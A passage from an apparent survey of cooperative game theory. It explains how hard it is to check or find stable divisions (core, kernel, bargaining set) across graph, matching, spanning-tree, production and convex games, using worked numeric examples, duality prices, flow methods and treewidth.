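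This argument scales well when it works, since it needs only a list of detours around the negative edges, but it can fail even for stable agreements. Suppose there are five players, p, q, 1, 2 and 3. Edges of weight 1 join both p and q to each numbered player, and edges of weight −1 join p to q and the numbered players to one another. No cut in this graph is negative, so the Shapley value, which gives p and q 1 each and the others nothing, is in the core. But each of the four negative edges needs a detour over at least two positive edges, so the detours need at least eight units of positive weight, and the graph has only six.

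With five players, an agent can check every coalition, and a different kind of short proof might work for larger games like this one. But no kind of short proof can work for every stable agreement in every graph game unless NP equals coNP. An agent who correctly claims that an agreement is stable may therefore be unable to give a short proof.

### Richer descriptions

MC-nets inherit this hardness from graph games, but their greater expressiveness doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class. Core membership remains in coNP because one pass through the rules is enough to confirm that a given coalition blocks the agreement. Deng and Papadimitriou found the same for an extension of graph games in which each weight belongs to a group of k players instead of a pair.

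Greco and colleagues showed that core membership stays in coNP even when calculating a single coalition's worth takes nondeterministic polynomial time, because the evidence against an agreement can include a certificate for the blocking coalition's worth. Finding that evidence may still take more work than in a graph game, since two problems can both be in coNP even if one takes a longer exponential search than the other.

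### Hardness without negative weights

In graph games, the difficulty comes entirely from negative weights. When every weight is zero or more, a polynomial-time method can check any imputation. In other games, agreements can be hard to check even when extra partners never do any harm.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that checking whether a division is stable is coNP-complete for issue tables, even when each issue concerns only three players and is worth either 0 or 1. In their games, adding a player to a coalition never lowers its worth, and merging two separate coalitions never lowers their total worth.

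Their construction resembles a situation in which a broker has three jobs, each worth 1. Contractors 1 and 2 are qualified for the first job, 2 and 3 for the second, and 1 and 3 for the third. Each job needs the broker and one qualified contractor, so the broker needs at least two contractors to complete all three. Suppose the broker receives 2.5. If each contractor receives 0.2, the broker and any two contractors receive 2.9 together but could earn 3 on their own, so they block the division. If each contractor receives a third, the same three players receive about 3.17, and no coalition would gain by leaving.

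The general problem behind this is vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some r nodes of a graph include at least one end of every edge. Here, the nodes are contractors and the edges are jobs. If there are T jobs, the broker receives T − ½ and each contractor receives 1/(2r + 1). A coalition that leaves a job undone earns at most T − 1, which is less than the broker's payment. A coalition that completes every job has ½ left after paying the broker, and this exceeds its contractors' payments only if there are at most r of them. Finding a blocking coalition therefore requires solving the vertex cover problem.

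The payments in this construction need not equal what the grand coalition earns. With 0.2 for each contractor, they total 3.1, but the three jobs bring in only 3. Conitzer and Sandholm allow this on purpose, and mention that an outside benefactor might pay the difference to hold the group together. They also note that raising the grand coalition's worth to match the payments would leave every other coalition's position unchanged. With issue tables, however, that would take an exponentially long table covering all the players. The construction therefore leaves open whether checking is still hard when the players divide exactly what they earn.

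### Matching games

In a b-matching game, players are again nodes, and each edge is a possible partnership with a nonnegative value. Each player has a capacity, the maximum number of partnerships it can join, and b is the list of these capacities. A coalition's worth is the highest total value its members can get from partnerships among themselves without exceeding their capacities.

When every capacity is 1, a coalition's best partnerships are separate pairs, so it is enough to check that the two players in each possible pair together receive at least the value of their partnership. *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* (Aziz and Csáji, 2026) explains that this test fails with larger capacities, because several partnerships can share a player. The paper cites results by Péter Biró and colleagues for the version in which each pair can form at most one partnership. Checking core membership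 in that version takes polynomial time if no capacity is above 2. With capacities of 3 it is coNP-complete, even if every partnership has the same value and all partnerships are between two separate sides, such as buyers and sellers.

In the other version, a pair can repeat its partnership, as when a supplier sells several units to the same shop. The complexity of this version was open until Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani (2025), in *On the Core of the b-Matching Game*, proved that checking membership is coNP-complete here too. The answer had not been obvious, because checking membership is coNP-hard for several other natural games, including ones based on network flows and spanning trees, but easy for the assignment game, a close relative with two sides and capacities of 1.

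Their proof starts from the knapsack problem, which asks whether any subset of a given set of items fits in a bag of capacity C and has a total value above A. Suppose the bag has capacity 5 and A is 6. The items have sizes 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 5. The first two fit exactly and are worth 7, so the answer is yes.

The translation turns the bag into a supplier with 5 units to sell and each item into a shop. Under the proposed agreement, the supplier receives A = 6. A shop for an item of size c and value a buys up to c units, at a profit of a + 1 per unit, and receives c(a + 1) − a. The three shops therefore buy up to 2, 3 and 4 units at profits of 4, 5 and 6 per unit, and they receive 5, 11 and 19. The supplier and the first two shops can earn 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23 on their own, but they receive only 6 + 5 + 11 = 22 under the agreement, so they would gain by leaving.

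The payments are set so that a shop helps such a coalition only if it buys its full amount. If it buys even one unit less, its sales bring in less than its payment, and the others would do better without it. If it buys the full amount, it brings in exactly *a* more than its payment, where *a* is the value of its item. The coalition's gain is therefore the total value of the chosen items minus *A*, so finding a coalition that gains means solving the knapsack problem.

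These payments add up to 41, but the four firms can earn only 29 together, so the payments are not an imputation. Gangam and colleagues proved that in a game with a single supplier, an imputation can be checked in polynomial time by confirming that no shop receives more than it adds to the grand coalition's earnings. Checking arbitrary payments in the same game, however, is coNP-complete.

To make the payments equal the total profit, the construction adds a second supplier, x, which can sell to all the original shops, and another shop, y, which buys only from the first supplier. These sales are so profitable that the original firms use their entire capacity on them when everybody works together. In the example, x has 9 units to sell at a profit of 36 each and receives 289, and y buys 5 units at a profit of 7 each and receives 29. All six firms together now earn 9 × 36 + 5 × 7 = 359, the total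 of their payments. The first supplier and the first two original shops still receive 22 in total and could still earn 23 on their own. In general, the enlarged game has a blocking coalition exactly when the original one does.

Checking a proposed agreement is therefore hard even for genuine imputations in games where every partnership has a non-negative value. It remains hard even though these games always have a non-empty core, so the players know in advance that some stable agreement exists.

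### The kernel and the bargaining set

Two well-known alternatives to the core exist whenever the game has an imputation. Both allow agreements that some coalitions could gain by leaving, provided that different players' threats balance.

Player i's surplus over player j is the largest excess of any coalition that contains i but not j. An imputation is in the kernel if, for every pair of players, their surpluses over each other are equal or the player with the smaller surplus receives only its stand-alone worth. In the three-player game worth 42, the division (4, 14, 24) gives each pair 2 less than the pair is worth on its own. Every player therefore has a surplus of 2 over every other, so this division is in the kernel, even though the core is empty.

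An agreement is in the bargaining set if every objection to it has a counterobjection. Player i objects to player j by proposing a coalition that includes i but not j and can give every member more than they get now. Player j counterobjects by proposing a coalition that includes j but not i, can give every member at least what they get now, and can match i's offer to anyone who was also in i's coalition.

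Greco and colleagues test the division (8, 10, 24) in the same three-player game. Player c objects to a by offering b 14 of the 40 that b and c can earn together, and keeping 26. Player a would have to match the 14 and keep 8, which takes 22, but a and b can earn only 20 together. The objection stands, so the division is not in the bargaining set. If c had offered b only 12, a could have matched it. The division (4, 14, 24) is in the bargaining set. It gives each pair 2 less than the pair can earn together, so whatever one player offers from one pair's extra 2, the other can match from another pair's extra 2.

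Deng and Papadimitriou conjectured that, even in graph games, checking whether a proposed agreement is in the kernel is NP-hard and checking whether it is in the bargaining set is Π₂ᴾ-complete. Greco and colleagues proved both conjectures and showed that the kernel problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. As with the core, these results also hold for MC-nets and for games in which calculating a coalition's worth takes nondeterministic polynomial time.

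| Concept | What makes an imputation fail | Always exists if there is an imputation | Checking an imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | A coalition could earn more than it receives | No | coNP-complete |
| Kernel | One player's surplus over another is larger than the reverse | Yes | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Bargaining set | An objection has no counterobjection | Yes | Π₂ᴾ-complete |

Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time method could solve if it got instant answers to questions in NP. For the kernel, one such question is whether any coalition that includes player i but not player j has an excess above 10. Repeating the question with different thresholds narrows the range until the surplus of i over j is known, and the same method works for every pair of players. Π₂ᴾ contains the problems of checking claims of the form "for every A there is a B", where A and B are short and the relation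 between them is quick to check. The definition of the bargaining set has this form because it requires a counterobjection to every objection.

Checking membership in the bargaining set or the kernel is at least as hard as checking membership in the core, and most complexity theorists expect it to be strictly harder. A blocking coalition proves that an agreement is outside the core. Proving that an agreement is outside the bargaining set requires an objection and a proof that none of the exponentially many possible coalitions supports a counterobjection. For the kernel, naming a coalition with a large excess gives a lower bound on i's surplus over j, but it doesn't show that j's surplus over i is smaller. If every failure under either concept had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP.

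## Is a stable agreement easier to find than to check?

In some games, players can find a stable agreement in a few simple steps, but no efficient method can check whether every proposed agreement is stable unless P = NP. In other games, checking a proposal is easy but finding a stable one is hard.

### Sharing the cost of a network

In a minimum-cost spanning tree game, players want to connect to a common source, such as a power plant, and must divide the cost of the network. Every possible link has a cost. A coalition's cost c(S) is the cost of the cheapest network that connects its members to the source without running through anybody else. Because the players divide a cost, the inequalities reverse. A division x of the total cost c(N) is in the core if

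x(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S,

so a coalition blocks if it pays more than its own network would cost.

Suppose a direct link to the source costs 4 for a, 6 for b and 7 for c. A link between a and b costs 3, one between b and c costs 2, and one between a and c costs 5. The cheapest network runs from the source to a, then to b, then to c, and costs 9. Under Bird's rule, each player pays for the first link on its own path to the source, so a pays 4, b pays 3 and c pays 2. Players a and b together pay 7, which is what their own network would cost. Players a and c pay 6 instead of 9, and b and c pay 5 instead of 8. No single player pays more than it would alone either, so the division is in the core.

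Bird's rule gives a core division in every such game, and one argument proves this for all coalitions at once. Suppose a coalition S builds its own network for c(S), while each outsider builds the link it pays for under Bird's rule. The links from any outsider lead to the source or a member of S, so the combined network connects everyone and must cost at least c(N). The outsiders' links cost exactly what the outsiders pay, so c(S) is at least the rest of c(N), which is what the members of S pay under the rule.

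Standard algorithms find the cheapest network quickly, and applying Bird's rule to it takes only linear time, as Dvořák, Kakatelis and Knop (2026) note in *Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games*. The result may seem unfair, because player a pays 4, the same as it would alone, while b and c get all the savings. An equal split of 3 each is also in the core here.

A particular fair division may be hard to find even when some stable division is easy to find. One such division is the nucleolus, which makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It is in the core whenever the core is non-empty, but Faigle, Kern and Kuipers proved in *Computing the nucleolus of min-cost spanning tree games is NP-hard* (1998) that no polynomial-time method can find it in min-cost spanning tree games unless P = NP.

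### Why other divisions are hard to check

Faigle, Kern and colleagues (1997) proved in *On the Complexity of Testing Membership in the Core* that checking whether an arbitrary division is in the core of a spanning tree game is coNP-hard. Dvořák, Kakatelis and Knop give a related proof based on vertex cover.

Three towns and three farms want to connect to a power plant. Each farm lies between a different pair of towns and can connect only to those two, at a cost of 4 per connection. The plant connects only to a hub, for 9. Each town can connect to the hub for 3 or to a relay station for 2, and the relay can connect to the hub for 3. The hub and the relay are players too. The cheapest network connects all the towns through the relay and costs 9 + 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 30. Under the proposed division, each farm pays 8, each town pays 2, and the hub and relay pay nothing.

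The hub, two of the towns and all three farms pay 28 between them. Their own network would cost 9 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 27, so they block the division. Each farm pays 4 more than its link costs, so the three farms provide a surplus of 12. The hub's link to the plant costs 9, which leaves 3. Each town in the coalition reduces this by 1, because it pays 2 and its link to the hub costs 3. Adding the relay would use up all 3. The coalition therefore gains only if two or fewer towns are enough to serve all the farms.

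For a larger map, Dvořák and colleagues set the costs and payments so that a coalition gains only if at most k towns can serve every farm. This is the vertex cover problem, with towns as nodes and farms as edges. They also proved that the check stays hard even when every link costs 0 or 1 and every player pays 0 or 1, although it is fast on some networks, such as trees.

### Prices that prove stability

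The core of a linear production game is never empty either, and Owen showed that suitable prices for the pooled resources give a stable division. *Avoiding unfairness of Owen allocations in linear production processes* (Perea, Puerto and Fernández, 2012) gives an example with three players, four resources and two products. We can think of the resources as parts for two devices.

A basic device needs one basic chip, one case and one battery, and sells for 1. A deluxe device needs one deluxe chip, one case and two batteries, and sells for 2. Player a has one chip of each kind, b has four cases and five batteries, and c has one basic chip. Together the three players can make two basic devices and one deluxe device, and earn 4. Players a and b can earn 3 without c, and b and c can earn 1 without a. No other coalition can make anything.

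If a basic chip has a price of 1, a deluxe chip has a price of 2, and cases and batteries have a price of 0, and each player receives the value of its parts, then player a receives 3, b receives 0 and c receives 1.

At these prices, the parts for a basic device cost 1 and the parts for a deluxe device cost 2, so neither device sells for more than its parts cost. Whatever a coalition makes, it cannot earn more than its parts are worth, and its members already receive that amount, so no coalition can block. The payments also add up to 4, which the players can earn by following the production plan.

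The prices come from the dual of the linear program that finds the best production plan. The dual minimizes the total value of the group's parts, on the condition that no product sells for more than its parts cost. If players are paid for their parts at any prices that meet this condition, no coalition can earn more by leaving, but the payments may add up to more than the group can earn. The duality theorem guarantees that the lowest total equals v(N), so payments at the optimal prices add up to exactly what is available.

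The prices and the production plan are a certificate of stability. A player can verify it by making one comparison for each product and checking that the totals match. A hundred players with the same four kinds of parts would still need only four prices, even though they could form about 10^30 coalitions.

*LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (Vazirani, 2023) compares this approach with the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. The theorem's linear program has a variable for every coalition, so it never led to an efficient method. The linear program for a production game grows only with the number of products and resources.

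In *From Individual to Shared Ownership*, Yu, Araldo and colleagues (2026) used dual prices to divide earnings among three simulated data centre operators that invest in a shared solar plant. The prices value each operator's electricity demand hour by hour, so an operator earns more if it needs power when shared solar is most valuable. With a government subsidy, the three operators receive $10.954 million, $10.698 million and $8.461 million over 20 years. Their total is $30.113 million, only about $11,000 more than the $30.102 million they would earn separately. A core division can therefore give no operator more than about $11,000 above what it would earn alone, so a rough guess could easily miss the core.

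### Stable divisions that no prices support

The game with the devices has many stable divisions. Player a can receive anything from 0 to 3, c anything from 0 to 1, and b the rest of the 4. Only (3, 0, 1) comes from dual prices, because the optimal prices are unique.

That division gives b nothing, although nobody can make a device without b's cases and batteries. The best plan leaves one case and one battery unused, and the dual price of a resource with leftovers is always 0. Perea and colleagues point out that this may lead players to get rid of their surplus. If b throws away one battery, every coalition can still earn as much as before. But a price of 1 for each battery and 0 for everything else now also works, giving b the whole 4. The divisions that dual prices can prove stable therefore depend on how the players' resources are described, even when no coalition's worth changes.

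According to Perea and colleagues, in some production games every core division gives nothing to a player whose resources the group needs. They propose a rule that ignores leftovers and can always give such a player something, but its divisions are not always stable.

With three players, checking each pair is enough to show that a division such as (1.5, 2, 0.5) is stable. But in general, checking whether an imputation is stable in a linear production game is coNP-complete, as Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2002) proved in *On computational complexity of membership test in flow games*. They first proved it for flow games, in which each player owns a pipe in a network and a coalition earns the most it can send from one end to the other through its own pipes.

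Flow games also have a stable division that is easy to find. It pays each owner the capacity of their pipes in the narrowest bottleneck, which is the set of pipes with the least total capacity that separates the two ends. Anything a coalition sends must pass through its own pipes in the bottleneck, so the coalition cannot earn more alone than this division pays it. Vazirani notes that this can give the entire profit to a single player. Other dual solutions sometimes spread it more evenly.

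*Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and $b$-Matching Games* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for testing whether a division in a flow game comes from dual prices. A division that passes is stable, but one that fails may be stable too.

In the assignment game, the matching game with two sides and capacities of 1, the same test is conclusive whether a division passes or fails. Shapley and Shubik proved in 1971 that every core division of this game comes from dual prices.

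Other production games approach this situation as more copies of each player join. *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear Programming Games* describes how the core shrinks towards the divisions that dual prices support. Suppose there are five copies each of a, b and c in the device game. Together they earn 20, and they would earn the same without one copy of b, because the other four copies of b have enough cases and batteries. So no copy of b can receive anything in a stable division. The only core division left gives 3 to each copy of a and 1 to each copy of c, as the dual prices do.

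### Convex games

Convex games have a different easy rule. A game is convex if

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) for all coalitions S and T,

where a coalition with no members counts as 0. Equivalently, a player never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. Graph games without negative weights are convex, because joining a larger group can only give a player more edges.

If the players join one at a time, in any order, and each receives the amount it adds on joining, the resulting division is in the core. Suppose the members of any coalition S joined in the same order but without the outsiders. Each would join a group no larger than before, so it would add no more than it received. The amounts they add would sum to v(S), so S receives at least v(S).

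The Shapley value is the average of these divisions. In a convex game, each division gives every coalition at least its worth, so the Shapley value does too and is therefore in the core.

The Shapley value was unstable in the three-player game where the pairs earn 20, 30 and 40 and all three players earn 45. That game is not convex, because two of the pairs earn a total of 30 + 40 = 70, which is more than 45. If the three players earn 72 instead, the game is convex and the Shapley value is (19, 24, 29). The pairs then receive 43, 48 and 53, well above the 20, 30 and 40 they could earn on their own.

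Computing a division from a single joining order requires the worths of only n coalitions, while the Shapley value can be hard to compute for games described in some compact forms. If the players draw the order at random, the resulting division is stable and gives each player its Shapley value on average. When players share costs instead, the matching condition is called submodularity. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) uses a greedy method that, under this condition, can optimise any linear objective subject to all the coalition inequalities.

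The players still have to know that their game is convex. In a graph game, they can tell from the signs of the weights. In other games, they may need some other reason to believe it, because checking the definition directly involves every pair of coalitions.

### Proving that no agreement is stable

Outside these special games, the core may be empty. Greco and colleagues showed that deciding whether it is non-empty is in coNP for MC-nets, a question Ieong and Shoham had left open. Their proof uses the certificates of at most n coalitions described earlier. The problem can seem harder than a plain coNP problem because the obvious way to show that the core is non-empty is to produce a division and prove that no coalition blocks it, which is a claim of the form "there is a division such that, for every coalition, ...".

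Such certificates always exist because of Helly's theorem on convex sets (sets that contain the line segment between any two of their points). If a finite collection of more than n convex sets in n-dimensional space has no point in common, then some n + 1 of those sets have no point in common.

A division among n players is a point in n-dimensional space. The points that satisfy one coalition's inequality form a convex set, and so do the points that pay out no more than v(N). The core is the intersection of all these sets. If it is empty, some n + 1 or fewer of the inequalities cannot all hold at once. One of these must be the limit on the total, because without it, paying every player enough would satisfy every coalition, so the rest come from at most n coalitions.

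In the game with 42, the certificate needs all four inequalities, one for each pair and one for the total, because any three of them can be satisfied together. For example, without the inequality for a and b, paying 40 to c and nothing to a or b would satisfy the other three.

A verifier calculates the worths of the named coalitions and of the grand coalition, then uses linear programming to confirm that no division satisfies all the inequalities. The result also holds when worths are hard to calculate but have short certificates.

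### When nobody knows the total

Conitzer and Sandholm found that core non-emptiness is NP-complete for synergy lists, rather than coNP-complete as it is for graph games and MC-nets. The complexity differs because the inputs contain different information. In a graph game or an MC-net, v(N) is quick to calculate, but there may be exponentially many inequalities to satisfy. With a synergy list, only the inequalities for the listed coalitions matter, but v(N) is hard to calculate.

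The proof starts from an NP-complete problem called exact cover by 3-sets, which asks whether, given a list of triples, some of them together include every item exactly once. An example has eight players, six numbered 1 to 6 and two called x and y. Each listed triple of numbered players is worth 3. Three other coalitions are worth 12 each: the six numbered players with x, the six numbered players with y, and the pair x and y.

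If the triples include {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, all eight players can earn 3 + 3 + 12 = 18. Paying 1 to each numbered player and 6 each to x and y gives every listed coalition at least its worth. If the triples are instead {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6}, any two of them overlap, so only one can form at a time and the total is 15. But the three coalitions worth 12 could each run for half the time and earn 18 in total, which is more than 15, so the core is empty by the Bondareva–Shapley condition. Deciding whether the core is non-empty therefore means deciding whether an exact cover exists.

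Here a "yes" answer has a certificate made up of a split of the players into listed coalitions and a division of what those coalitions earn. The split proves that the players can earn the total. If no listed coalition blocks the division, then no other split earns more, because at least one coalition in a better split would receive less than its worth and block the division.

The problem is NP-complete without v(N), but the players can solve it in polynomial time if they are given that number. They solve a linear program with one inequality for each listed coalition and one for the total, which produces a stable division if there is one.

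A group may already have this number, because it needs a joint plan before it can earn anything to divide. Carriers that merge their deliveries, for example, have to plan their routes anyway. But the plan has to be the best possible. If splitting the agents into coalitions differently would earn more in total, any division of the plan's earnings gives some coalition in that split less than its worth.

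Knowing v(N) is not enough when only the grand coalition can transfer money. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest this could happen if a market institution enforces payments but collapses when some players leave. Suppose any two of three players can leave and earn 1 each, but cannot pay each other afterwards. A pair leaves only if both members gain, so paying one of them 1 is enough to keep both. Paying 1 to each of two players therefore keeps every pair from leaving, but paying only one player does not, because the other two can still leave together.

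With many players and a limited budget, choosing whom to pay is the vertex cover problem again, and deciding whether any stable division exists (whether the core is non-empty) is NP-complete. Players can still check a proposed division by going through the listed pairs. The reverse is true in spanning tree games, where players can easily find a stable division but cannot efficiently check an arbitrary one.

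### Choosing a division or receiving one

Players who are free to choose their division can look for one that comes with a proof of stability. In the previous section's matching game with six firms, finding the coalition that blocked the proposed payments required solving a knapsack problem.

The firms could instead set a price for each unit of capacity. Suppose the price is 30 for supplier x, 6 for each of the three original shops, 7 for shop y, and 0 for the first supplier. The three shops then receive 12, 18 and 24, x receives 270, y receives 35, and the first supplier receives nothing. The total is 359, exactly what the firms can earn. Each unit sold uses one unit of capacity on each side, so it is enough to check, for each possible partnership, that the two prices add up to at least the profit on the sale. All seven partnerships pass, which shows, without a search through the coalitions,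 that none can block.

A group that is given a division by someone else has no such choice. It can ask for supporting prices as proof that the division is stable, but a stable division may have none. A group that rejects every division without this proof will reject some stable ones.

Rules that produce a stable division, along with a proof that it is stable, exist only for special games. Dual prices, for example, can fail when some decisions have to be whole numbers. In the earlier example of three towns and a pumping station, the dual price of 0.1 per million would give the towns 1.8 in total, but they earn only 1 if they have to buy whole stations.

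The same gap matters in facility location games, where players share the cost of opening facilities and connecting to them. According to *Fair Core Imputations for the Assignment Game* (2024), dual prices give core divisions in these games only if the linear program and the whole-number problem have the same optimum. In general, core membership and core non-emptiness are both NP-complete for these games. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (2026) proves that, in a broader class of games, the core is non-empty exactly when a suitable linear relaxation has the same optimum as the original problem. The core then consists of the optimal dual solutions.

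Unless NP equals coNP, there are graph games with a non-empty core in which no stable division has a short proof of stability. If every graph game with a non-empty core had a stable division with such a proof, the division and its proof would certify that the core is non-empty. Core non-emptiness would then be in NP, and since it is coNP-complete, NP would equal coNP.

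## Which agreements can be checked quickly?

Unless P = NP, no method can quickly check every agreement in every graph game or MC-net. A method can still be fast for a particular kind of game if the structure of the players' interactions lets one calculation cover many coalitions at once.

### Teams without harmful interactions

When a graph game has no negative weights, Deng and Papadimitriou turn the check into a maximum-flow problem. Such a problem asks how much can flow from a source to a sink through pipes of limited capacity, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. The network has a node for each edge of the game and a node for each player, as well as the source and the sink. It has three kinds of pipe:

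- from the source to each edge, with a capacity equal to the edge's weight
- from each edge to the two players at its ends, with unlimited capacity
- from each player to the sink, with a capacity equal to the player's payment

We can think of the flow as money. Each edge's income enters from the source and splits between the two players who earn it, and no player can pass on more than their agreed payment. The weights and the payments each add up to v(N), so the flow cannot exceed v(N). If it reaches v(N), it distributes all the income from every edge and gives every player exactly their agreed payment.

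A full flow proves that the agreement is stable. If both ends of an edge are in a coalition S, all of that edge's income goes to members of S. The members may also receive income from edges they share with outsiders, and this is never negative, so every coalition S receives at least v(S) in total.

Suppose the edge between a and b has weight 4, the one between a and c has weight 6, and the one between b and c has weight 2. To reach the proposed division (5, 3, 4), edge ab can give 1 to a and 3 to b, edge ac can give 4 to a and 2 to c, and edge bc can give its 2 to c. Everyone gets the agreed payment, so no coalition blocks. Under the division (2, 7, 3), b is supposed to get 7, but b's two edges bring in only 6, so the maximum flow is 11 instead of 12. Players a and c block this division because together they receive 5 and could earn 6 on their own.

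The missing unit of flow equals the excess of a and c, and this is no coincidence. The largest flow always equals the capacity of the narrowest bottleneck. A bottleneck cannot include a pipe of unlimited capacity. For some coalition S, it must therefore contain the payment pipes of S and the income pipes of every edge that is not inside S. Their capacity is

x(S) + v(N) − v(S),

which is v(N) minus the excess of S. The narrowest bottleneck therefore identifies the coalition with the most to gain by leaving. For 100 players with an edge between every pair, the network has 5,052 nodes and 14,950 pipes, which is a small problem for a computer.

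With negative weights the argument fails, because a member of S may be bearing part of a loss from working with an outsider, and leaving would avoid that loss. But the check is still quick if only a few players account for all the negative edges. Suppose every negative edge has at least one end among h particular players. We can try all 2^h choices of which of these players leave. For each choice, the only effect a negative edge can have is a fixed penalty on the player at its other end. All the edges between the other players are non-negative, so a flow calculation finds the best choice of which of them leave.

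In the earlier game with four agents, the negative edges were ac and bd. Fixing a and b covers both edges, so four flow calculations are enough. A team of 100 in which ten members account for all the conflicts needs 1,024. The method becomes impractical when conflicts are spread so widely that no small group of players is involved in all of them.

### When larger groups make everyone more useful

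Graph games without negative weights are convex, so nobody adds less by joining a larger group. Every convex game has a fast check, as long as a single worth is quick to calculate. Write f(S) = x(S) − v(S) for what S would lose by leaving. In a convex game,

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S∪T) + f(S∩T) for all coalitions S and T.

The payments cancel because both sides count each player's payment the same number of times. This leaves the convexity condition with its signs reversed, so f is submodular. Known algorithms can minimise any submodular function in polynomial time while looking up the worths of only polynomially many coalitions. If the minimum of f is negative, the coalition that attains it blocks the agreement. If the minimum is zero, the agreement is in the core.

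Stable agreements in convex games also have short certificates. If players join one at a time and each is paid the value it adds, the resulting division is stable whatever the order, and so is any average of such divisions. Conversely, every division in the core is a weighted average of these divisions, and in a game with n players, n joining orders are always enough. For example, suppose that in a convex game the pairs ab, ac and bc earn 20, 30 and 40 and all three players earn 72. The order b, a, c gives (20, 0, 52) and the order c, a, b gives (30, 42, 0). Their average is (25, 21, 26), so anyone who knows that the game is convex can confirm from these two orders that (25, 21, 26) is stable.

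Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer's *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) uses submodular minimisation to find how far below zero a division can push the largest excess. Their method looks up fewer worths than earlier methods by a factor of n³, and they apply it repeatedly to find the nucleolus.

If each interaction involves only a few players, a single linear program can replace the general algorithm. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (Tiwary et al., 2026) gives such a program for convex games described by MC-net rules, where each rule requires at most three players to be present and none to be absent. The program's size is proportional to n³. Similar programs work for larger groups, but under conditions stricter than convexity.

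The program works by breaking the game into simple pieces. As an MC-net, the game with 72 has pair rules worth 20, 30 and 40 and a rule for the trio worth −18. The same game is the sum of

- 18 copies of a small game in which each pair earns 1 and the trio earns 2
- pair rules worth 2 for a and b, 12 for a and c, and 22 for b and c

A division of the small game is stable if nobody gets more than 1. A division of the whole game is stable exactly when it is a sum of stable divisions of the pieces. For example, (25, 21, 26) is stable because it is such a sum. The 18 copies of the small game can give each player a total of 12. The pair rule worth 2 gives 1 each to a and b, the one worth 12 gives everything to a, and the one worth 22 gives 8 to b and 14 to c. The flow method works the same way, except that every piece is a single edge.

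All this depends on knowing that the game is convex. In a graph game, checking the signs of the weights is enough. A linear program can test for convexity in polynomial time when each interaction involves at most three players, but the test is NP-hard when interactions can involve four or more. Tiwary and colleagues also show that, unless NP equals coNP, some of these harder games are convex but have no short proof of convexity.

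If a group wrongly assumes convexity, the algorithm may miss a blocking coalition. The group can still trust any blocking coalition the algorithm finds, because it can confirm the result with one sum.

In a real team, convexity means that no member can substitute for another and that members don't get in each other's way as the team grows. Specialists who each need the others' work may fit this description. Two translators with the same languages don't fit it if there is only enough work for one, because the second adds less once the first has joined. The recommendation game is not convex for the same reason.

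### Sparse dependence and treewidth

Some teams have many substitutes and conflicts, but each member's work affects only a few others. In these teams, dynamic programming can check an agreement by going through the members in order and storing only the information needed to check the remaining members.

Suppose four players, a, b, c and d, form a path in which edge ab has weight 4, bc has weight 1 and cd has weight 5. Together they earn 10 and propose to divide it as (1, 2, 3, 4).

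We go along the path and keep two numbers for each player. Among coalitions of the players visited so far, the first number is the largest excess of any that includes the current player, and the second is the largest excess of any that doesn't, counting the empty coalition's excess as 0.

| Player | Largest excess with this player in | Largest excess with this player out |
|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 0 |
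| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | −1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

Player a alone earns nothing and gives up a payment of 1, so the first entry is −1. If b joins a, they gain the edge of weight 4 and b gives up 2, so the excess is −1 + 4 − 2 = 1. If b leaves without a, the excess is −2, so the entry for b is 1. For c, joining b is better than leaving without b, and gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. If c is left out, the largest excess stays at 1. For d, joining c gives −1 + 5 − 4 = 0, so the largest excess is still 1, with d left out.

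The largest number in the last row is 1, so some coalition would gain 1 by leaving. We find that coalition by tracing the 1 back through the table, which shows that it leaves out d and c and includes b and a. Together, players a and b receive 3 and could earn 4 on their own.

If the division is (1, 3, 3, 3) instead, the last row contains two zeros, so no coalition blocks. The calculation for c doesn't depend on whether a has joined, because a and c share no edge, so the table doesn't have to list every coalition. For a path of 100 players, the table has only 200 entries.

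All the weights in this example are positive, so the flow method would have worked too. But the table also works with negative weights, because each step just adds the edge's weight.

If another edge joined d to a, the path would become a ring. We would then have to record whether a is in until we reached d, so the table would need four entries per player. Treewidth measures how much information a method like this has to store. We arrange the players in overlapping groups, called bags, which form a tree. Two players who share an edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain a given player must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, in the arrangement that makes that bag as small as possible. A path or any other tree has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a graph in which every two of the n players share an edge has treewidth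 n − 1.

Ieong and Shoham use this idea to check agreements in MC-nets. They first draw a graph that joins any two players mentioned in the same rule. For each bag, the algorithm considers every choice of which of the bag's players are in the coalition. For each choice, it records the worst result among the coalitions that match it and may also include players from the part of the tree already covered. Once a player appears in no further bags, the algorithm keeps only the worse of the results with and without that player. Where two branches of the tree meet, it adds their results and subtracts the part counted in both.

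The running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but not with the number of players. With 100 players and a treewidth of 10, there are at most 2^11 = 2,048 choices for each bag, and about 100 bags are enough. With a treewidth of 60, there can be up to 2^61 choices for a single bag, which is too many to check.

The same algorithm can be used to decide whether the core is non-empty and to find a stable division if there is one. A linear programming method generates a candidate division, and the algorithm checks it. If a coalition blocks the division, the method uses that coalition's inequality to generate the next candidate, and it finishes after a polynomial number of rounds. Greco and colleagues showed that membership in the kernel of a graph game can also be checked in polynomial time when the treewidth is small and the weights are not very large.

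A short MC-net can have a large treewidth. When n users all know the same product, the recommendation game needs only n rules, but the last rule includes every user. All n users must then share a bag in the tree decomposition, and the table for that bag has 2^n entries.

Treewidth tends to be small when a team divides into units with only a few people linking one unit to the next, as in a supply chain or a company whose departments communicate through their heads. Adding one coordinator who works with everybody raises the treewidth by at most 1, because the coordinator can be added to every bag of the tree decomposition.

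### All-or-nothing projects

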